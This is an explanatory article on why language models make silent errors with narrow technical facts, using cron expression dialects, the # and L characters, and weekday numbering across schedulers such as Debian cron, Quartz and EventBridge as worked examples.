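# Reliability of language models on narrow technical facts: cron syntax and similar cases

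## Specifications, dialects and two kinds of failure

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that generates text after training on a very large amount of existing text. Programmers and system administrators routinely ask these models small technical questions, such as which option makes a command skip hidden files, what arguments a library function takes, or how to write the line that starts a backup every Monday. Many of the answers are right, but some contain a *hallucination*, a plausible but false statement that is often worded just like a correct one.

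A technical fact is *narrow* when it is exact and specified in a document, so that an answer is either right or wrong. Such facts tend to differ between versions of a program, and one character can change the result. "Cron starts programs at set times" is a broad fact, because it can be worded in hundreds of ways and a loose wording is still true. But the line that makes cron start a program at nine on Mondays has only a handful of correct forms, and most similar lines mean something else.

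### The five fields

Cron is a job scheduler that runs in the background on Unix-like systems and starts commands at times its users choose. It originated at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1975. People use it for backups, log clean-up, reports and other recurring work. Each user keeps a text file, called a crontab, with one job per line. Each line begins with a *cron expression*, a short string of fields that specifies when the job runs, followed by the command.

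The expression `0 9 * * 1` means 09:00 every Monday. The ranges below come from the *crontab* page of the POSIX Programmer's Manual. IEEE and The Open Group publish POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems.

| Field | Allowed values | In `0 9 * * 1` | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 0–59 | `0` | on the hour |
| Hour | 0–23 | `9` | nine in the morning |
| Day of month | 1–31 | `*` | every date |
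| Month | 1–12 | `*` | every month |
| Day of week | 0–6, Sunday is 0 | `1` | Monday |

Once a minute, cron compares the current time with each line and starts that line's command if the fields match. It keeps no count of earlier runs. A field can hold a number, a range (`1-5`), a list with commas (`1,15`) or an asterisk, which stands for all valid values. An asterisk in a day or month field therefore means that the day or month doesn't matter, while an asterisk in the minute field matches sixty times an hour.

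If one of cron's two day fields (day of month and day of week) is an asterisk, the other determines which days the job runs. If both hold values, the job runs on any day that matches either one, so `0 0 1,15 * 1` runs at midnight on the first, the fifteenth, and every Monday.

### One name, several languages

A *specification* is the document that defines what a tool must accept and what each input means. The specification for crontab is POSIX, which covers only the `crontab` command and the format of the file. It does not mention a cron daemon (the background program that does the scheduling) because its writers saw no reason to require that design in future systems.

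An *implementation* is a program that carries out a specification, often with differences and additions. Paul Vixie wrote the most influential cron implementation in 1987, and most Linux and BSD versions descend from it. Debian and FreeBSD maintain their own versions, and Red Hat split off another, cronie, in 2007. Cronie's manual page, Vixie's *crontab(5)*, dated 2012, describes several features that POSIX lacks: 7 as a second number for Sunday, three-letter names for days and months, steps such as `*/2` for every second value, and shorthands such as `@daily`. Each of these is an *extension*, syntax that an implementation adds to the specification.

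Even closely related cron implementations document different extensions. Cronie's manual allows ranges of names, such as `mon-fri`, but Debian's *CRONTAB(5)* prohibits them. Debian's program may accept them anyway, since the parser in FreeBSD's *entry.c*, which comes from the same Vixie code, reads names at both ends of a range. Debian's manual also documents a departure from POSIX. Its cron runs `0 0 */2 * sun` only on Sundays with an odd date, because it treats any day field that begins with an asterisk as unrestricted. Under Debian's reading of POSIX, the job should run on every Sunday and on every odd date.

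The minute field `6~15` can produce a random minute, an error or a fixed minute in three cron programs that share an ancestor. In current cronie, cron picks a random minute from 6 to 15 when it loads the file. The copy of Vixie's parser that CentOS keeps, from an earlier version of cronie, has no rule for the tilde, and going by its code it would reject the line with the message "bad minute". FreeBSD's parser would read the 6 and skip everything up to the next blank, so the job would always run at six minutes past the hour.

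A *dialect* is the version of a syntax that one implementation accepts. The dialects of cron programs descended from Vixie's differ in minor details, while other dialects differ in the number of fields. Quartz, a scheduler for Java programs, takes six or seven fields, starting with seconds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has two schedulers with different rules. The newer one requires five fields and accepts an optional sixth for the year, according to AWS's *Schedule types in EventBridge Scheduler*. The older one requires all six, according to *Setting a schedule pattern for scheduled rules (legacy) in Amazon EventBridge*.

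| Scheduler | Fields | 09:00 every Monday |
|---|---|---|
| POSIX crontab | 5 | `0 9 * * 1` |
| cronie | 5 | `0 9 * * 1` or `0 9 * * mon` |
| Quartz | 6, or 7 with a year | `0 0 9 ? * MON` |
| EventBridge Scheduler | 5, or 6 with a year | `cron(0 9 ? * MON *)` |
| EventBridge scheduled rules | 6 | `cron(0 9 ? * MON *)` |

The question mark means "no particular value", and both Amazon schedulers demand it in one day field whenever the other holds an asterisk. The ordinary `0 9 * * 1` is therefore invalid there, and in Quartz it is a field short. (Quartz and Amazon also number the weekdays differently, which is why the table uses names.)

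Copying a Quartz expression into a Linux crontab can be worse than the reverse. Quartz's tutorial gives `0 0 12 * * ?` as the expression for noon every day. When this precedes a command in a crontab, cron reads the first five fields as minute 0, hour 0, the twelfth of the month, any month and any weekday, and it treats the question mark as the start of the command. The file installs without an error, and nothing happens until midnight on the twelfth, when the shell tries to run a program named `?`.

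Some differences between schedulers are not visible in the schedule line itself. The time zone for a 9 in the hour field, for example, depends on the implementation. Debian's cron uses the machine's configured time zone, and users cannot choose another. In cronie, a user can set the time zone by writing `CRON_TZ=Japan` above the jobs, but Debian's cron would treat that line as an ordinary variable and leave the schedule unchanged. When the clocks go back in autumn and 02:30 occurs twice, a job set for 02:30 runs twice according to cronie's manual but once in EventBridge Scheduler.

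Any of these products can use the word "cron" because nobody owns it. Quartz's tutorial presents its scheduler as an offshoot of the Unix tool and calls each of its own strings a "cron expression" without qualification. The Open Cron Pattern Specification, which appeared in 2025, attempts to formalize the Vixie dialect and add common extensions. Croner is one library that follows it. Its reference page, *Pattern*, claims compliance with versions 1.0 through 1.4 and notes one deviation in how the library handles daylight saving time.

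### How a model answers from memory

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a few characters long. In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of real text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that followed a little more probable. After trillions of tokens, those numbers encode much of what the text contained. Later rounds of training teach the model to answer questions, but it still produces text one token at a time. When asked for a cron expression for 09:00 every Monday, it computes which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces `0 9 * * 1` because training has made that continuation likely, without looking up the syntax in a manual.

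Predicting likely text works well where the training text is plentiful and consistent. There is plenty of text about cron, but writing about Vixie cron, Quartz and EventBridge uses the same vocabulary and often doesn't name the scheduler. A likely continuation of "cron expression" may therefore be correct for one dialect and wrong for the one the user is running. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them check a line field by field, but they still rely on what they learned from the same training text.

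A model that can search the web, read the installed manual page or run the line through a parser can check its answer against an outside source. It still has to find the right manual, and users who ask for "a cron line" often do not say which scheduler will read it. The model could also ask them, or decline to answer (*abstention*). How well its confidence matches its accuracy (*calibration*) is a separate question.

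### Visible and silent failure

Suppose a user wants a job to run at midnight at the end of Monday, and the model answers `0 24 * * 1`. The hour field only goes up to 23. The FreeBSD and cronie parsers both check each number against its field's limits, so both report "bad hour". This is a *visible failure*, meaning an error that the tool reports, which lets the user correct it.

Harter's *Errors in crontab file, can't install* (October 2026), a guide from the monitoring company Cronitor, explains that when a field is invalid, the `crontab` command reports the file, line number and bad field, does not install the file, and leaves the previous crontab in place. On Debian and Ubuntu the reported line number is one too low, but the user still knows that something is wrong. Red Hat's *Unable to add cron entry* shows the same kind of rejection for a bad minute. Fixing the error takes a minute or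 two and perhaps another question to the model.

That protection depends on the line passing through the `crontab` command. Harter explains that if a bad line is already in the directory where cron keeps its files, Debian and Ubuntu cron log a syntax error and run none of the jobs in that file. Cronie still runs the file's other jobs. The failure is then visible only in the logs.

Suppose a user asks for a job at 09:00 every Monday and the model answers `* 9 * * 1`, which differs from the correct line by one character. The job runs every minute from 09:00 to 09:59, sixty times each Monday, or about 3,100 times a year where the user wanted 52. This is a *silent failure*, a wrong result that the tool carries out without any error. A cron parser can't catch the mistake, because the line is valid and another user might want that schedule. The line would also pass Cronie's `crontab -T`, which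 tests a file's syntax before installation. A list of the next few run times would expose the mistake at once. Without one, someone will notice sixty copies of an email to customers on the first Monday, but may never notice sixty rounds of deleting old temporary files.

The distinction matters more when no person reads the line before it takes effect. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied it in agents, systems in which a language model issues commands and edits files itself. Althoubi calls a refused action a "clean failure" because the agent gets a signal and can try again. One experiment used 640 edits to 224 Python files, each edit with a correct result fixed in advance, and varied how the edits identified the place to change. When edits gave line numbers and the file had since shifted by a single line, 99.1% of the files were corrupted with no error. When edits quoted the exact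 code to replace and the program refused ambiguous matches, no edit silently changed the wrong place. Edits of this kind often failed to apply, but the program reported the failures.

Althoubi concludes that whether anything can catch a mistake in time depends more on the form of an action than on the model behind it. The program can compare the quoted code with the file, but it has nothing to compare a line number with. A cron expression is much closer to a line number. It holds five terse values and no record of what the user wanted, so a parser can reject an impossible hour but can't recognise an unwanted one.

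Published figures on how often models make such mistakes mostly concern models older than those in use in December 2026. For example, dbish's *CronGen*, a benchmark on GitHub, tested Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which have each had several successors. The older results are still good evidence about the form of the errors, because the dialects still conflict and the parsers still accept any valid line, but they are much weaker evidence about the present error rate, which is probably lower.

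## Asking for the first Monday: the # and L characters

Suppose a user asks a model for a cron line that starts a report at 09:00 on the first Monday of each month, and the model answers `0 9 * * 1#1`. The answer looks well informed. The time is correct, the 1 stands for Monday, and `#1` picks the first Monday of the month. Several schedulers do accept that notation. The cron programs on ordinary Linux and BSD machines don't support it, but some of them take the line anyway and run the job every Monday. (The line is a constructed example, not an extract from a named model's transcript, so it is no evidence of how often models make this mistake.)

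### What a field may hold

The POSIX Programmer's Manual allows only an asterisk, numbers, ranges and lists in a field, so `1#1`, `L`, `W` and `?` are invalid. The format uses `#` only to begin a comment line.

The five fields of a POSIX cron schedule can't express "first Monday", and a correct answer for a POSIX system has to start by saying so. A line can list both the dates 1 to 7 and Mondays, but cron runs a job when either day field matches, so such a line runs the job on all seven dates and on every Monday.

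POSIX makes users responsible for writing valid fields and does not require programs to treat `1#1` as an error, so the result depends on the implementation.

### What the characters mean where they work

| Character | Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `#` | Day of week | Which occurrence of that weekday in the month | `MON#1`, the first Monday |
| `L` | Day of month | The last day of the month | `L` |
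| `L` | Day of week | The last such weekday of the month | `5L` in Croner, the last Friday |
| `W` | Day of month | The working day nearest to a date | `15W`, nearest to the 15th |
| `?` | Either day field | No particular value | `?` |

Each character has its own rules. In Croner, `W` never crosses into another month, so when the first is a Saturday, `1W` means Monday the third, not the Friday before. `LW` is the last working day of the month. AWS permits only one entry in a day-of-week field that contains a `#`, so `3#1,6#3` is invalid in EventBridge Scheduler. The last Friday there is `6L`, not `5L`, because the two dialects number weekdays differently.

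Of the four characters, the question mark varies the most in meaning between systems. EventBridge requires it in some expressions. Croner treats it as an asterisk and discourages using it in expressions meant for more than one system. Some cron programs replace it with the daemon's start time.

### The same line in different schedulers

Debian's cron still uses a patched version of the parser from Vixie (1994). The parser reads a day-of-week entry by collecting letters and digits until it meets another character. In `1#1`, it collects the first `1` and stops at the `#`. A hyphen there would start a range, but without one the parser marks Monday and finishes the entry. A comma would then start another entry. If the parser finds any other character, it skips to the next blank, so it ignores `#1` without a message.

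Judging from this code, the line installs without an error and the job runs every Monday, 52 times a year instead of the 12 the user wanted. `MON#1` gives the same result.

The first run can be correct. If a user installs the line on Saturday, December 5, 2026, the job first runs on Monday the 7th, which is the first Monday of the month. The first wrong run comes on the 14th, when the user may have stopped checking.

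FreeBSD's parser would also run the job weekly, since it drops the `#1` just as it drops the end of `6~15`. Both parsers once had a similar problem with slashes and read a field such as `1/20` as a plain `1`. Somers (2006), in *cvs commit*, corrected this in FreeBSD, where `1/20` in the minute field now means minutes 1, 21 and 41. Kastner (2015), in *crontab-entry-parsing-fixes.patch*, instead made Debian's parser reject a slash after a single number. Neither fix changed the code that skips to the next blank, so both parsers still accept a `#`.

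Debian shipped Kastner's patch in revision 199 of the *cron* package, in September 2025. Debian's package tracker lists fifteen later revisions, the newest from November 2026, and one of those may have changed the behavior. The tracker lists revision 197, from before the patch, for the current stable release, so a machine on that release most likely runs the job every Monday.

Cronie parses numbers more strictly. The copy of Vixie's parser that CentOS keeps allows only a comma, a hyphen, a blank or the end of the line after a single number, so the `crontab` command rejects a file with a `#` there and prints "bad day-of-week". The same model answer therefore fails with an error message on Red Hat's systems but silently on Debian's.

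Quartz should reject the line because it is one field short, and EventBridge Scheduler should reject it because it lacks the required question mark. A plain `0 9 * * 1` has the same problems. Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across many machines, passes its five-field schedules to a Go library that has no rule for `#`, so Kubernetes should report an error. Croner accepts the line and runs the job on the first Monday.

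| Scheduler | Result for `0 9 * * 1#1` | What works for the first Monday |
|---|---|---|
| POSIX crontab | Invalid | Weekly line plus a date test |
| Debian cron | Runs every Monday | Weekly line plus a date test |
| FreeBSD cron | Runs every Monday | Weekly line plus a date test |
| cronie | Error, "bad day-of-week" | Weekly line plus a date test |
| Quartz | Error, too few fields | `0 0 9 ? * MON#1` |
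| EventBridge Scheduler | Error, no question mark | `cron(0 9 ? * MON#1 *)` |
| Kubernetes | Error | Weekly schedule plus a date test |
| Croner | Runs on the first Monday | `0 9 * * 1#1` |

The other three characters mostly cause visible errors in Debian's cron, but only because of how its parser collects text. The parser reads letters and digits together, so it rejects `5L` and `15W`, which are neither numbers nor weekday names. It also rejects a question mark, which contains no letters or digits. But Croner accepts `5#L` as another way to write "last Friday", and Debian's parser would read that as every Friday.

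### The crontab command and /etc/cron.d

The user sees those errors only if the line is installed with the `crontab` command. Administrators, software packages and AI agents can also place jobs in `/etc/cron.d`, a directory of system-wide schedule files that cron reads directly. No program checks these files when they are saved. Vixie (1994) notes in a comment in Debian's version of *user.c* that cron checks users' own crontabs before accepting them, but not the system ones.

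Suppose the file `/etc/cron.d/reports` on Debian holds three working jobs, and someone adds a fourth for the last Friday of the month with `5L` in its day-of-week field. When cron next loads the file, it writes "bad day-of-week" and the file's name to the system log. It then ignores the whole file, as it does with a faulty user crontab, so the three old jobs stop running and the new one never starts. A person who watches only the new job could easily miss that the others have stopped. An agent that wrote the file would receive only confirmation that the write succeeded.

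With `1#1` instead of `5L`, the parser would find no error, so there would be no log entry. The other jobs would continue, and the new one would run weekly.

Cronie would keep the three old jobs running, but its error also goes to the log. Users have long complained about this. In Red Hat's *Poor error handling for bad lines in system crontab*, a user reported in 2006 that a line of gibberish in `/etc/crontab` left no trace even in the log, and Marcela Mašláňová, who was working on cron there, saw the same thing. The logging had improved by 2012. In Red Hat's *crond should complain if the crontab file is not understood* (2012), a user had left out the username that system crontab files require, so cron would have read the command `echo` as the username. The user saw no error. Mašláňová replied with the log entry, "bad username", and pointed out that people who use the `crontab` command see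 their errors immediately.

### A preview from a different parser

A list of upcoming run times will normally show that a job meant to run monthly is set to run weekly, but only if the list comes from the program that will run the job. In Render's *Unable to set Cron hash for day of week*, a customer of the cloud hosting company describes trying to schedule a job for the first Wednesday of the month. The web interface displayed the correct schedule for `3#1`, but the customer could not save it. Submitting it in a configuration file also failed, with the message "Failed to parse int from 3#1". The code that described the schedule supported `#`, but the code that had to accept it tried to read `3#1` as a whole number.

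Render replied that such characters are "bespoke" additions. Its documentation links to an encyclopedia article on cron, and Render said that anything the article marks as working only in some implementations probably doesn't work on its platform. As workarounds, it suggested either leaving the schedule as `0 8 * * 3` and having the program check whether it is the first Wednesday, or running a separate worker process that queues the job.

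The Render customer was lucky that the mismatch caused an error. Croner's web page *Cron Expression Builder & Tester* lets people test expressions in Croner's dialect. A user who checks `0 9 * * 1#1` in a tester like this, with the extra characters switched on, sees a list of first Mondays. The check makes the user more confident in the line, but if the user then installs it on Debian, the job runs weekly.

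### A line that works, and its own trap

For ordinary cron, the usual solution is to schedule the job weekly and test the date in the command. The first Monday of a month always falls on one of the first seven dates, so this line does what the user asked:

`0 9 * * 1 [ "$(date +\%d)" -le 7 ] && /usr/local/bin/report`

Cron starts the command every Monday. `date +%d` prints the day of the month, and the report runs only if that number is 7 or less.

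The backslash before the percent sign is easy to overlook. POSIX requires cron to turn an unescaped percent sign in the command into a line break, run only the text before it, and pass the rest to the command as input. Without the backslash, the command would work when pasted into a terminal, but in cron the shell would receive `[ "$(date +` and stop with a syntax error.

Published versions of the workaround contain this kind of mistake. Red Hat's *[RFE] Modify cron syntax to allow scheduling jobs on the nth weekday*, a feature request, shows the date test with no backslash, though the web page's formatting may have removed it. Debian's *crontab(5)* has an example for the morning after the first Thursday, and its web version prints the test as `date +d`, with no percent sign. That command prints the letter d, which would never match a date from 02 to 08, so the job would do nothing every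 Friday and report no error. The likely cause is the markup language of manual pages, in which a backslash followed by a percent sign prints nothing. A model that reproduced Debian's example exactly would give a wrong answer from an official source.

Because the workaround is hard to write and read, the Red Hat request proposes that cronie accept `mon/1` for the first Monday, on the grounds that this resembles the slash in the other fields. The resemblance is a problem because the slash already sets a step size. Going by FreeBSD's parser, `mon/1` means "from Monday to the end of the week in steps of one", which is every day.

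Other people have proposed different syntax. In 2011 a user wanted a job to run only on Sundays between the 15th and the 21st, and Red Hat closed the report as a known limitation, with a ticket for possible future work. A patch dated January 2023 would let Debian users write `&&` before the day-of-week field to require both day fields to match. Georges Khaznadar, who maintains the package, replied with the manual's first-Thursday example, including the faulty `date +d`, and planned to close the bug report. If all these proposals had been adopted, cron users would have three ways to write "first Monday", each working only on some machines.

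### How a model could come to mix the dialects

Reference pages that put several dialects side by side are a plausible source of `1#1`. This is an inference from how training works, not the result of an experiment. Tools Harbor's *Cron expression for every Monday*, for example, has a single table with two entries for the first Monday of the month: `cron(0 9 ? * MON#1 *)` for AWS, and `0 9 1-7 * 1` as a "Unix trick". (The Unix entry is wrong. Cron would run that job on each of the first seven dates and on every Monday besides.)

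Some manuals also fail to distinguish Unix cron syntax from other versions. AWS's page on schedule types gives a job at 8 a.m. on the first Monday of every month as an example of what a "cron expression" can schedule, but this works only in extended syntaxes such as AWS's, not in Unix cron. The documentation of a Go library on pkg.go.dev lists `* * * * ?` among "standard crontab specs", although the POSIX crontab format doesn't include the question mark. The documentation cites an encyclopedia article as its definition of the format.

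In text like this, a word in parentheses or a column heading may be the only sign that `#1` belongs to AWS or Quartz. A model could then combine the five fields and the number for Monday from Unix cron with the `#` from Quartz. The result is also correct Croner syntax, so a model could produce it by remembering Croner accurately but using it for the wrong program.

If this account is right, naming the scheduler in the question should help, because the model would then rely more on text about that scheduler. Asking about "Debian's cron, installed with `crontab -e`" is much better than asking about "cron".

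### The Open Cron Pattern Specification

The Open Cron Pattern Specification (OCPS) sorts the common extensions into numbered versions, each of which adds to the one before it. Croner's *OCPS Compliance Test Suite*, a file of automatic checks, groups the features like this:

| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The five fields of Vixie cron, with names, ranges, lists and steps |
| 1.1 | Nicknames such as `@daily` |
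| 1.2 | Optional fields for seconds and year |
| 1.3 | `L`, `W` and `#` |
| 1.4 | `+` to require both day fields to match, `?` as a second asterisk, and rules for clock changes |

The checks test each feature against real dates. For instance, `0 0 * * 2#2` must match July 8, 2025, the second Tuesday of that month, but not July 1. If a scheduler's makers stated which version they follow, a user or a model could tell at once whether `1#1` is valid, since it is valid from version 1.3 onward. Version 1.4 adds another way to ask for the first Monday, `0 9 1-7 * +MON`, which means a Monday that falls on one of the first seven dates of the month.

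The clearest adopter is Croner, which has versions for JavaScript, Rust, Python, .NET and C++. But Croner's documentation appears under the account name Hexagon, and the specification's author is addressed by the same name in a discussion of it. The standard and its fullest implementation therefore seem to come from one developer, so Croner's support is little evidence of whether other projects will adopt the standard.

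In that discussion, Sergey, who maintains another cron library, Cronos, welcomed the attempt but could not promise much time for it. Sergey's main concern was clock changes. Sergey argued that a job set for every 30 minutes should keep running through the repeated hour in autumn, and that a daily job set for 02:30 should still run on the spring day when the clocks skip that time. According to Croner's reference page, version 1.4 recommends that jobs skip missing times and run only once in a repeated hour, but the same section also recommends following Vixie cron, which does neither consistently. Croner follows Vixie cron, and its test suite still describes version 1.4 as a draft.

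Wider adoption of OCPS faces practical obstacles. AWS requires a question mark where OCPS would accept an asterisk, and its customers already have schedules written that way. Debian maintains 89 of its own patches to cron, and its tracker has no record of 86 of them being sent to the original project, so adopting the standard in one program would not bring it to all the others. Administrators would also still need to know which version of the standard each machine follows, since a line can be valid under 1.3 and invalid under 1.0.

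The OCPS specification may make model answers worse before it improves them. As pages about OCPS accumulate, more training text will present `0 9 * * MON#1` as a five-field cron expression that complies with a published standard. That is correct for Croner, but in Debian's cron the same line starts the job every Monday, unless someone changes the parser.

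## When 5 means Thursday: weekday numbers

Schedulers that accept `#` differ on which day the number before it represents. The same difference affects ordinary weekday numbers, where it causes trouble more often because far more jobs run "every weekday" than "on the first Monday".

The POSIX Programmer's Manual numbers weekdays from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday. Quartz and EventBridge also start the week on Sunday, but count from 1.

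| Number | POSIX crontab | Quartz and EventBridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sunday | Invalid |
| 1 | Monday | Sunday |
| 2 | Tuesday | Monday |
| 3 | Wednesday | Tuesday |
| 4 | Thursday | Wednesday |
| 5 | Friday | Thursday |
| 6 | Saturday | Friday |
| 7 | Invalid (Sunday in Vixie's descendants) | Saturday |

The range `1-5` therefore means Monday to Friday in a crontab and Sunday to Thursday in Quartz, and it is valid in both. Rejecting it in a Quartz parser as a likely mistake would be wrong, since Sunday to Thursday is the normal working week in Egypt and several other countries. Only 0 is a valid weekday number in a crontab but outside Quartz's range, so it should cause an error.

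Suppose a model gives a Quartz user `0 0 9 ? * 1-5` for a job at nine every weekday. The job runs five times a week, as the user wanted, but from Sunday to Thursday. If the user sets it up early on a Monday morning, it runs correctly through Thursday. The first error is a missing run on Friday, which is easier to overlook than an extra run. Counting the month's runs would not help much either, because the total would be about right.

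### The third Friday of January 2027

With `#`, which picks one occurrence of a weekday in the month, the error can be larger than a day. The expression `5#3` picks the third Friday if 5 means Friday, and the third Thursday if 5 means Thursday. In January 2027, which begins on a Friday, those dates are the 15th and the 21st, six days apart.

The third Thursday of a month is the day before the third Friday, unless the month begins on a Friday, as January and October do in 2027. In those months it comes six days after. A user who set up such a job in early December 2026 would see it run on Thursday the 17th instead of Friday the 18th. That looks like a time zone problem, but if the user moved the job a day later, its next run would be on January 22 instead of January 15.

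The encyclopedia article on cron that Render recommends to its customers gives `5#3` as the third Friday of every month. It introduces `#` as one of several characters that only some schedulers support, "such as the Quartz Java scheduler". But according to Quartz's *Lesson 6*, the third Friday in Quartz is `6#3` or `FRI#3`, and Quartz's cron tutorial gives `0 15 10 ? * 6#3` for 10:15 on that day. The article notes that EventBridge numbers weekdays from 1 but has no such note for Quartz.

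The article's example is correct for other schedulers. Spring, a framework for Java programs, uses `#` and `L` as Quartz does but keeps cron's weekday numbers. Poutsma, in *Class CronExpression*, gives `5#2` for the second Friday and warns that Quartz numbers the days differently. Croner also uses 5 for Friday. The business software company Infor follows Quartz, and its *Syntax for the schedule expression* gives `6#3` for the third Friday and `2#1` for the first Monday.

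| Scheduler | Required fields | `1-5` | `5#3` in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POSIX crontab | 5 | Monday to Friday | Invalid |
| Croner | 5 | Monday to Friday | Friday 15 |
| Spring | 6 | Monday to Friday | Friday 15 |
| Quartz | 6 | Sunday to Thursday | Thursday 21 |
| EventBridge Scheduler | 5 | Sunday to Thursday | Thursday 21 |
| Infor | 5 | Sunday to Thursday | Thursday 21 |

The number of fields and the presence of `#` are not enough to determine which weekday numbering applies. Someone who sees six fields and a question mark might reasonably guess Quartz, but that guess would be wrong if the expression were written for Spring.

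Experienced programmers get this wrong too. The programmer tvahrst (2024), in *Document cron-vs-quartz parsing convention for dayOfWeek part in CronExpression*, reported that Spring read `2#3` as the third Tuesday and said it should be the third Monday. The report included a proposed fix, four tests, and a table of weekday numbers that was wrong about cron, with 0 for Saturday and 2 for Monday. A Spring maintainer labeled the problem a bug, then worked out the same day that cron and Quartz number weekdays differently. Spring had used cron's numbers for years and changing them would have been hard, so the maintainers changed the documentation instead.

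### The Rovo case

Rovo, the AI assistant of the software company Atlassian, made this mistake in October 2025. Dan W (2025), in *Rovo prompt for creating CRON statement to run an automation*, describes asking it for a schedule that ran every other hour from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday. The schedule was for an automation in Jira, Atlassian's project-tracking product, which uses Quartz-style expressions, but Jira rejected Rovo's answer.

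The answer had two errors. It used an asterisk in the day-of-month field, where Jira requires a question mark, and it gave the days as `1-5`, which are `2-6` in Quartz. Both would have been correct in a crontab.

A validator can detect only the asterisk error. Jayesh Raghuvanshi, who wrote the accepted reply, called the missing question mark the most common validation error in Jira's cloud automations and quoted the error message about needing a `?` in one of the day fields. A user who fixed only that error would have had a valid schedule for Sunday to Thursday. Dan W was lucky that the answer contained a visible error as well as a silent one, because the visible one led several people to read the line closely.

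Dan W at first recalled telling Rovo that the schedule was for Jira. On checking, the prompt turned out to say only "automation". A new prompt that named Jira produced this line, which Dan W reported as valid:

`0 6,8,10,12,14,16,18 ? * MON-FRI`

(As posted, the line has five fields, while Raghuvanshi's `0 0 6-18/2 ? * MON-FRI` has six. The zero for the seconds may have gone missing when Dan W copied it.)

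The new answer fixed both faults, which fits the idea that naming the scheduler steers a model toward text about that scheduler. But the evidence is weak because Dan W tried each prompt only once, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the second prompt also worded the hours differently.

The manuals make the original mistake easy to understand. The POSIX manual's example for "every weekday morning" uses `1-5`, and so does the weekday example in cronie's *crontab(5)*. The Quartz tutorial and the AWS examples use `MON-FRI`. In training data drawn from these pages, `1-5` would appear next to "weekday" mostly where it means Monday to Friday, and Quartz's `2-6` would rarely appear.

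People who learn cron from the web pick up the same habit. In *cron expression what wrong with this one*, scarter (2023) wrote `0 7 * * 1-6` for a job in the data software FME because most of the guidance scarter found online described five fields. FME needed a Quartz-style expression, and a reply suggested `0 0 7 ? * MON-SAT`, which worked. If scarter had added the missing field and the question mark but kept `1-6`, the job would have run from Sunday to Friday.

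### Two explanations of one expression

People often check a cron expression by having a program translate it into English. This works only if the translator uses the same weekday numbers as the scheduler. In *Cron Schedule evaluation mismatch with the recommended testing website*, Doshi describes two translators that disagreed about a schedule in Dynatrace, a monitoring product. The schedule had `1-5` in the weekday field. Dynatrace's help text described it as "Monday through Friday", but the testing site Dynatrace recommended described it as Sunday to Thursday.

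Dynatrace's support team told Doshi to follow the testing site and promised to correct the help text. So the wrong explanation was in the product, beside the field where users type the schedule. A user who wanted Monday to Friday would have typed `1-5`, read the help text and felt sure the schedule was right. Doshi had not yet confirmed the support team's answer by watching a job run.

Asking a model to explain its own cron expression may not reveal a weekday error. A model that wrote `1-5` on the assumption that 1 is Monday will probably explain it on the same assumption, so the explanation will match the request even if the schedule is wrong. Software that explains cron expressions can also use the wrong numbering. The JavaScript library cRonstrue has a setting for whether 1 means Sunday or Monday, and the setting's name suggests that the default is Monday. A programmer who kept that default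 for Quartz schedules, where 1 means Sunday, would show users the wrong days.

Checking the scheduler's own list of upcoming run times avoids this problem. Eggington (2024), in *Croner Day of Week Index Inconsistency*, caught the error that way in Windmill, a platform for running scripts. Windmill's documentation gave `1-5` for Monday to Friday, but the preview showed runs from Sunday to Thursday. To find out which parser was in use, a member of Windmill's team asked Eggington to try `0 0 0 ? * 1#1`, which Windmill rejected as "Invalid cron syntax". Eggington had version 1.423.0, which predated Windmill's switch to Croner in 1.430.0, and the documentation described the newer version. The old parser rejected an unsupported character but accepted `1-5` without an error, even though it numbered the days differently.

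When Windmill changed its syntax, it left existing schedules on the old one, so one installation can contain two schedules that both use `1-5` but run on different days. Windmill tells users who are moving an old schedule to the new syntax to check the preview before saving, and warns that they cannot go back. The preview should show the names of the days, because a date such as 2027-01-21 doesn't help someone who doesn't know it is a Thursday.

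### Writing MON-FRI

Weekday names remove the ambiguity. In every scheduler covered here that accepts a range of names, `MON-FRI` means Monday to Friday. A scheduler that doesn't accept one should report an error rather than silently run on the wrong days. If Rovo's first answer had used `MON-FRI`, correcting its faulty asterisk would have produced the right schedule.

Names also help with months. *Lesson 6* numbers months from 0 to 11, while the Quartz tutorial numbers them from 1 to 12 and uses 11 for November. A model that followed *Lesson 6* would write 11 for December, and under the tutorial's numbering the job would run a month early. Writing `DEC` avoids this problem because it means December under either numbering.

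The drawback is that some systems don't accept names. POSIX allows only numbers, so `1-5` is portable among Unix systems, while `MON-FRI` is portable between Unix and Quartz. Debian's older *crontab(5)* banned ranges of names, but the edition of *crontab(5)* dated April 2026 drops the ban and gives `Mon-Wed` as an example. Confusion over these ranges dates back to at least 2000, when osman complained in *Bug 8507* that Red Hat's version of Vixie cron refused `mon-sat`, and Bill Nottingham replied that `Mon-Fri` worked fine.

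Software can also translate the numbers. zeroclawlabs, an AI assistant written in Rust, accepts ordinary five-field expressions but schedules jobs with a library that numbers the days from 1 for Sunday. Its code turns `0 9 * * 1-5` into `0 0 9 * * 2-6` and leaves day names unchanged. The code treats an expression that already has six fields as using the library's numbering, so it doesn't change the numbers. As a result, `0 9 * * 1-5` runs from Monday to Friday, while `0 0 9 * * 1-5`, which differs only by a zero for the seconds, runs from Sunday to Thursday. The developers intended this and test for it, but a model that added the seconds field would shift the schedule a day earlier.

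### Requests that leave out the scheduler

The error was partly the fault of Dan W's first prompt, which didn't say that the schedule was for Jira. No model can know which program will read a line if neither the request nor its context indicates it. But users who don't know that the dialects differ have no reason to name one, and Dan W believed the prompt had mentioned Jira.

Rovo also had context beyond the prompt. It is Atlassian's own assistant, so a request there for a schedule to run "an automation" most likely concerns an Atlassian product, and Atlassian could have said so in the model's standing instructions. The request gave the days in words, and the model introduced the silent error when it converted "Monday - Friday" into digits.

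A model could give the cron line and state which scheduler it assumes, for example, "This is for Unix cron; Jira and other Quartz-based schedulers need a different format." A Jira user would spot the problem at once, and a crontab user would lose a few seconds. Always asking which scheduler the user has would avoid such mistakes, but it would be tiresome, because many people who ask for a cron line do want one for a crontab and would have to sit through an extra exchange. The note does little for someone who copies the line without reading further, which is another reason to write the days as names wherever the assumed dialect allows it.

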